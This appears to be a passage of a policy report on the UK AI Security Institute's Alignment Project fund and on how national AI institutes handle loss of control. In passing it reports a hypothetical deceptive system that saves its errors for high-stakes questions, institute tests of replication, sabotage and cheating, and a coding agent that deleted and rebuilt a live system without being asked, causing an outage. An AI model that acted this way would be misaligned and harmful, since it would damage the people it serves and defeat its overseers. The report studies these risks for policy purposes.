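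But this works only if the first system can judge probabilities accurately and the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors along the way don't overturn it. The team expected most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. It also wanted experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments arise when AI systems debate. After leaving the institute in 2026, Irving said there was still no good solution.

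Even a perfect set of rules would leave the fourth claim in the sketch unproven. A system that answers correctly 99.9% of the time will give about 1,000 wrong answers to a million questions. If the errors are random, most will concern something trivial. But a deceptive system might save them for the questions that matter most, such as whether its successor is safe.

### The first round

The project attracted far more applications than it had money to fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 awards in eight countries, so about 7% of applications succeeded. If the whole £27 million went to these projects,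 the average award was about £450,000. The projects' fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

The institute described three of the projects in detail:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
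- **Rules and incentives.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of incentives to AI systems. One of their subjects is memory, because developers can make an AI system forget. For example, a company could ask an agent the same question twice, erase its memory in between and compare the answers.
- **Predictable training.** Today's training methods produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to find out whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

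LawZero's project is closest to a usable system. The other two could improve many systems if they succeed, but each is at least one step further from a product. This is a sensible mix for a fund that doesn't know which approach will work.

The fund might have supported more proposals. In late 2025 Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. The fund then raised £12 million, close to the lower figure, but 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals still received nothing. It is unclear from the announcement how many of these were rejected for lack of money and how many because reviewers thought them too weak.

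### The missing second round

In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, according to the project's website, a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason.

The alignment team had just lost several of its leading members. In June, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau announced a new non-profit, Resolution, and more of the team's researchers planned to join them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left for family reasons and still thought many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments. The departures may have made it harder to run another round, because the team had reviewed the applications and advised the researchers.

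In early December 2026 the first grants were less than ten months old, too recent to judge the fund by its published results. Research inside the institute gives some idea of what the work can produce. Irving describes a paper by institute researcher David Africa, which found that training a model to be consistent can accidentally make its written reasoning harder to read. A later paper found that a lighter form of training avoided this. That is useful to developers, who rely on written reasoning to monitor their models, but it is far from a general method for keeping AI under control.

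### The case for public money

Much of the argument for state funding depends on whether companies neglect important work. Irving says they do hardly any theory, because decades of progress in machine learning have led them to trust experiments. He has an interest in saying so, since Resolution is raising money for theory, but his explanation is plausible. A company can try an experimental method on its next model, whereas a theorem about much more capable systems may not help it sell anything for years.

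The underlying dispute is whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to systems that people can no longer supervise. Irving recalls disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who expected a model trained on good behaviour to generalise well as it grew. Irving's doubts come partly from his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems.

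Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do. Publicly funded theory may turn out to be unnecessary if Amodei is right, but if he is wrong, the companies' experiments could miss the problem until it is too late. A government can reasonably pay for the theory as insurance without knowing who is right, because the damage would also fall on people outside the companies.

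Public funding can also produce results that everyone can use. A company that discovers a safer way to train models may keep it secret or ignore it if it gives no advantage over rivals, but academics have strong reasons to publish. OpenAI's Mia Glaese made a related point when the company joined the fund, saying that independent teams should test assumptions that differ from the developers'.

The fund was also meant to enlarge the field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites researchers who may never have considered working on alignment. The alignment team thought that ten times as many theorists could work on problems it already knew about, most of which don't depend on progress elsewhere. Applications from 466 institutions suggest that the researchers exist. But Resolution points to a shortage of experienced people who can lead new teams, which grants of this size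 won't quickly fix.

Charity is a less dependable alternative to government funding than it looks. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of charitable funding for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce funding for safety research even if the models remained just as dangerous.

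Ministers also said that alignment will help people trust and adopt AI. This is a weaker argument for public money, because AI companies would profit from that trust and could pay for the alignment work themselves.

### A small fund in an expensive field

The fund was large for its field when it launched. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, compared with about $20 million for the new fund. A year later, the fund looked much smaller relative to other funding. The full £27 million is worth about $36 million, the same as Redwood's grant, and Resolution alone wants to raise an initial $100–150 million.

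Britain also funds related work through other programmes. ARIA, a state agency for ambitious research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. In October 2026 the government set out about £600 million of funding, largely to counter health and security threats from AI. The largest share was for biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic offered that initiative up to £200 million in credits for their models. Biological threats attracted far more money than alignment, even though the government treats both as serious.

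Other states mostly contribute through partnerships or programmes of their own. Canada and Australia support the British fund, and CIFAR advertised it to Canadian researchers (Davidson, 2025, in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The White House called for similar research in its AI Action Plan a week before the British launch.

The best reply to the objection about size is that a few hundred thousand pounds can pay a small group of mathematicians for years, though it would buy very little training of a leading model. But theory's cost advantage may be shrinking. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do much of the research, so future grants may have to pay for computing on a scale closer to the companies'.

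### The companies' money

The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support its fund. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money won't influence project selection, which the institute oversees. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because the institute had reviewed the applications before OpenAI publicly joined. In a later round, the institute might hesitate to support research likely to show that OpenAI's methods fail if it hoped for another £5.6 million, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

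Some of the fund's advisers also have more than one role. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, took a lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, though she was writing about ARIA, not the Alignment Project. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. The institute could reduce the concern by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

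Excluding the companies would also have a drawback, since they control the most capable models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that some researchers doubt voluntary coalitions can keep up while private companies largely control access to these systems. Researchers can do theoretical work without such access, but they need it to test their theories on leading models.

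### Results that may come too late

Irving's own forecast is the strongest reason to doubt that the fund he helped to create will produce results in time. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he considers ten possible. The institute made its first awards almost seven months after the launch, and researchers have known about the problem of obfuscated arguments for years without solving it.

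At the launch, Irving said that progress was too slow and that he hoped the fund would increase the chance of safe AI. The fund's method helps somewhat with speed, because many people can work on separate gaps at once. Irving has since moved from recruiting more researchers to automating the research. Resolution expects theory to benefit most because a computer can check a proof, and cites an AI system's recent disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But somebody still has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

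Even if AISI-funded researchers find a safer method, it will help only if companies adopt it, and no British law would oblige them to. Resolution observes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their largest models. Irving thinks safer methods may be slower and more expensive, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, which would make them hard to use in a race between companies. He therefore also wants governments to coordinate a slowdown.

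## Whether naming loss of control changes what an institute does

In November 2023 the British government made loss of control one of its institute's four priorities for testing, and three years later the institute had tests, specialist teams and a research fund for it. The American record makes it doubtful that the wording produced this work. President Biden's order of October 2023 named the evasion of human control, but hardly any published testing followed. The US centre's mission leaves out loss of control, yet the centre later helped write the government's guidance on it.

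### Official texts and public work

The table compares each body's texts with its public work. It counts only work on what AI systems do unprompted, or on abilities that would help them escape their overseers, so it leaves out tests of jailbreaks and hijacked agents. A dash means there is no clear public example, which doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

| Body | Where the risk appears | Published tests | Research funding | Guidance |
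|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Command paper; ministerial statements; research agenda | Replication, sabotage, cheating | Alignment Project and smaller grants | Planned |
| US AISI (to June 2025) | Definition in an executive order; "system autonomy" in a presidential memorandum | AI development only | – | A draft that quotes the definition |
| US centre (since June 2025) | Absent from the mission; control is a research goal in the AI Action Plan | Cheating in evaluations | – | Key Practices, with the NSA and CISA |
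| China (CnAISDA) | TC260's framework, but not the association's stated task | – | – | TC260's framework |
| South Korea | Launch statement and website, but not the Act's list of tasks | – | Plans for its own alignment research | – |
| Canada | Website, as systems that "hinder human oversight" | – | Contributes to the Alignment Project | – |
| Japan | Absent | – | – | – |
| Singapore | Absent | – | – | Hosted talks on research priorities |
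| France | Absent | – | – | – |
| EU AI Office | Code of Practice | – | – | Code of Practice |

Whether an institute has a text that names loss of control is a poor guide to whether it tests for it. South Korea and the EU both have such texts, but only Britain has published test results on replication or sabotage. The link with research funding looks stronger, since Britain and Canada both name loss of control and both pay for outside research. But they pay into the same fund, which Britain created and Canada joined, so they are closer to one case than two.

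The match between wording and work at the British institute is also partly automatic. The risk appears most clearly in the institute's research agenda, and the staff who write an agenda usually go on to run the tests in it. An institute following its own plan doesn't show that a minister's words changed anything. Cases where the official wording changed first and the work changed afterwards would be better evidence.

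### What followed when the wording changed

In 2025 Britain's institute expanded its work on loss of control while the government gave the term less prominence. In February, Kyle's statement reduced loss of control from a named priority to a possible risk "from the models themselves". Within a month the institute was hiring separate teams for control and alignment. It then opened a grant fund, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* quotes Hogarth, the institute's chair, on the need for "human oversight over autonomous systems". The institute explained that AI capabilities were growing faster than the means of controlling them, a reason that has little to do with ministerial wording.

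The wording of the American mandate changed twice. Biden's order was in force for almost 15 months, and the test results US AISI published in that time did not cover evasion of human control. The order is a weak test of whether naming loss of control changes what an institute does, because it mentioned evasion of human control only in a definition. The memorandum of October 2024 directed US AISI to test for autonomous malicious behaviour, but the deadline fell after Biden left office.

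Autonomy disappeared from the list of risks in June 2025, but there was hardly any published work on it to interrupt. The omission may have prevented new tests, but there is no way to count them.

NIST had started work on the subject of the October 2026 Key Practices before that summer's incidents, so the practices were not purely a response to them. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people met on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's first disclosure, to discuss incidents that included harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST traces the resulting report to the AI Action Plan. In this case official wording seems to have led to work, although it came through NIST's cybersecurity programme and also covered attacks and misuse.

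In another case, Lutnick told the centre in his statement to assess adversaries' AI, and it went on to evaluate several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wording seems to matter more when it assigns a specific task to a specific office than when it only mentions a danger.

### Money and staff

The British and American bodies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with how their mandates describe the risk.

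| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 | Voluntary; agreements with five developers |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication of evaluations | Continues | Stopped in June 2026 |
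| Link to the head of government | Its chief technology officer has also advised the prime minister | The commerce secretary asked two White House officials to help manage it |

The British budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times the centre's $15 million and British staff at more than three times the centre's. ABC News gives the American budget as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British one. The $15 million figure is higher because it includes a federal technology loan spread over two years, but both comparisons imply a similar British total.

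The gap will probably grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI measures in October, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reports that the package includes another £120 million for the institute. If the government spread this over three years, the annual increase alone would be more than three times the US centre's current budget.

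The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the AI Security Institute roughly 100 employees in all, but the institute reports over 100 technical staff on its website. The institute's figure is probably more reliable, and it excludes policy and operations staff.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 what the centre would need to do the jobs it already has under the AI Action Plan. It assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else. The think tank arrived at a minimum of $84 million a year:

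- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations;
- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry;
- $3.5 million to bring experts on frontier AI into government;
- about $32 million for leadership, support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing.

It also described a limited version of the centre for $26 million, which could run basic evaluations but could not work with DARPA, the Pentagon agency that the Action Plan chose to run its research programme on control. On this estimate, the centre has not had enough money to work on control even though a presidential plan names the subject, which is a strong argument that an institute's budget matters more than the wording of its mandate.

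The Institute for Progress is campaigning for a larger centre, but at least one of its assumptions looks too pessimistic. It thought even the $26 million version could not bring AI incident response into industry standards. The centre had less money than that when it wrote the Key Practices, which cover much the same subject. NIST, NSA and CISA shared the work, and voluntary guidance takes less effort than an industry standard, but a small staff evidently can do something about agents that escape control.

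A small budget also does not explain how the centre spent its money. The centre could compare DeepSeek's models with American ones, so it could probably have run self-replication tests like the early British ones. Instead, it concentrated on the risks and foreign systems named in its instructions. The wording of those instructions may therefore have had its greatest effect on what the centre left out.

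### Access, publication and closeness to power

Legal powers cannot explain the difference between the British and American bodies, since neither can demand access to a model. The EU AI Office has that power but has published no tests of its own on loss of control, because it makes developers assess the risk.

Access to models doesn't explain much either. According to Transformer, the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government's export controls took it offline. But in Transformer's comparison of system cards, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none that the American centre found.

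This is good evidence that the British institute has more visible influence on what developers fix. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because a vulnerability is often a way for a hostile user to get round a model's safeguards. Two companies' cards are also a small sample, and developers choose which findings to publish, so the centre may have reported others privately.

Limits on what an institute can publish may distort the comparison. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research after the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. But the administration let it publish guidance in October. These limits would explain why the recent American record contains so much more guidance than testing. A count of public tests therefore probably understates what the centre did.

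Both bodies are close to the head of government, but with very different results. The British AI Security Institute uses this closeness to attract job applicants. Its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. When the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham in November 2026, his office published their letter the next day.

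In the United States, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, which had since lost two directors and stopped publishing evaluations. Transformer found that the centre had played only a peripheral part in the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Being close to power seems to help an institute mainly when the people in power want its findings heard.

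The comparison covers too few institutes to show whether naming loss of control in a mandate changes what an institute does. Most of the nine have little or no public work on the subject, and at least six factors besides wording could explain the differences between them. Britain is ahead of the United States on several of these factors, so comparing the two cannot separate their effects. A government that worries about loss of control tends to name it in the mandate and fund work on it, as Sunak's did. That worry would then explain both the wording and the work, and copying the wording elsewhere might achieve nothing.

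### Proposals for a larger American centre

The proposals to enlarge the US centre differ in funding far more than one might expect given its short list of tasks.

| Proposal | Yearly budget | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Put the centre into law with roughly its present work |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier models; more work on Chinese ones |
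| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | Testing, emergency advice, and research on alignment and control |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million | Carry out all the relevant tasks in the AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Expand the centre and license independent auditors |

The House Science Committee advanced the first of these on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted to authorise much more than $20 million, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule prevented it. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, also drafted the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan. That draft would require developers of frontier models to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

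The proposal most relevant to loss of control is also the oldest, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025). It would give the centre "a clear mandate" to test models for deception and power-seeking, and to pay for research on alignment and control. The centre would have 80–150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to keep foreign states from stealing the models it tests. This is a large part of why setting it up would cost another $155–275 million. Under the proposal, the White House would also examine whether the centre needs powers to obtain models and to demand information after an incident.

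The $84 million estimate falls well inside the Federation's range, although the Institute for Progress does not list loss of control among the centre's tasks. Naming the risk therefore might not make a properly funded centre much more expensive to run. People who can build a realistic test of hacking can also build one of deception, and they can run both on the same computers.

### The arguments for writing the risk into a mandate

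Supporters of naming the risk can argue that a written task should be harder for the next government to drop. The record so far is mixed, and ministers and presidents can evidently rewrite such texts whenever they like. In Britain, loss of control stayed in the mandate when Labour replaced the Conservatives, but bias, which was in the same command paper, was dropped. In the United States, Trump removed the clause on human control on his first day.

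A statute would give better protection, but no country has put loss of control into the statutory tasks of its institute. South Korea's institute has tasks set by law, but loss of control isn't one of them. The British government has named the risk, but not in a law. The argument from continuity may well be right about statutes, but nobody has tested it.

Hiring is another reason to be explicit. A specialist in alignment has more reason to join a body that promises work on alignment, and the British institute lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" in its mission on its website. But Transformer listed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as the US centre's head of AI safety a year after Lutnick had left the subject out of its mission. Recruits may reasonably care more about how politicians treat the centre's staff than about the wording of its mission. In April 2026 the White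 House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

Officials can also cite a named risk as a duty that needs funding. The 2027 budget request supports this in general, because part of its $16 million increase is for evaluating Chinese models, one of the tasks in Lutnick's statement. There is less evidence that officials have used loss of control this way. In Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, the passage on the centre's $10 million mentions research, standards and testing without naming any risk. The British government justified its October package by citing cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats". The Alignment Project is the clearest example of ministers giving public money specifically to keep AI under human control.

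That money may matter more than the text that secured it. *Signals in the Noise* ranks lasting funding from outside the AI industry above any other structural step for detecting loss of control. It also identifies a neglected area between testing a model and using it. In December 2025, an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* also warns of passive loss of control, which the British command paper left out. That omission may partly explain why the institute has published far less on passive loss of control than on replication.

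### The arguments for leaving it out

A general mandate lets an institute respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. The US centre could study cheating agents and help write guidance on control incidents without waiting for a new mission statement. But it is hard to hold an institute to a task it was never given. If the US centre had written nothing about control incidents, it could truthfully have said that its mission did not mention them.

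Political cover is a more cautious reason for not naming loss of control. An administration suspicious of "AI safety" may tolerate research on agent security or measurement that it would cancel under a more alarming name. Nobody can test whether different wording would have changed what happened in 2025, but the centre did survive, and MacKenzie saw bipartisan support for its continuation. Even if vague wording helped the centre survive, it did not protect its director, its announcement of new testing agreements or its freedom to publish, and it did not bring much influence. In July 2026, Transformer judged that the centre was not under threat but had been sidelined.

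The strongest practical argument is that a small body should concentrate on harms that testers can already show. With only $15 million, time spent on a disputed risk leaves less for hacking or biological weapons. This argument is weaker now than it was in June 2025, because agents have since broken into outside systems and the government's own guidance covers such events. By the standard in Lutnick's statement, these events count as demonstrable risks.
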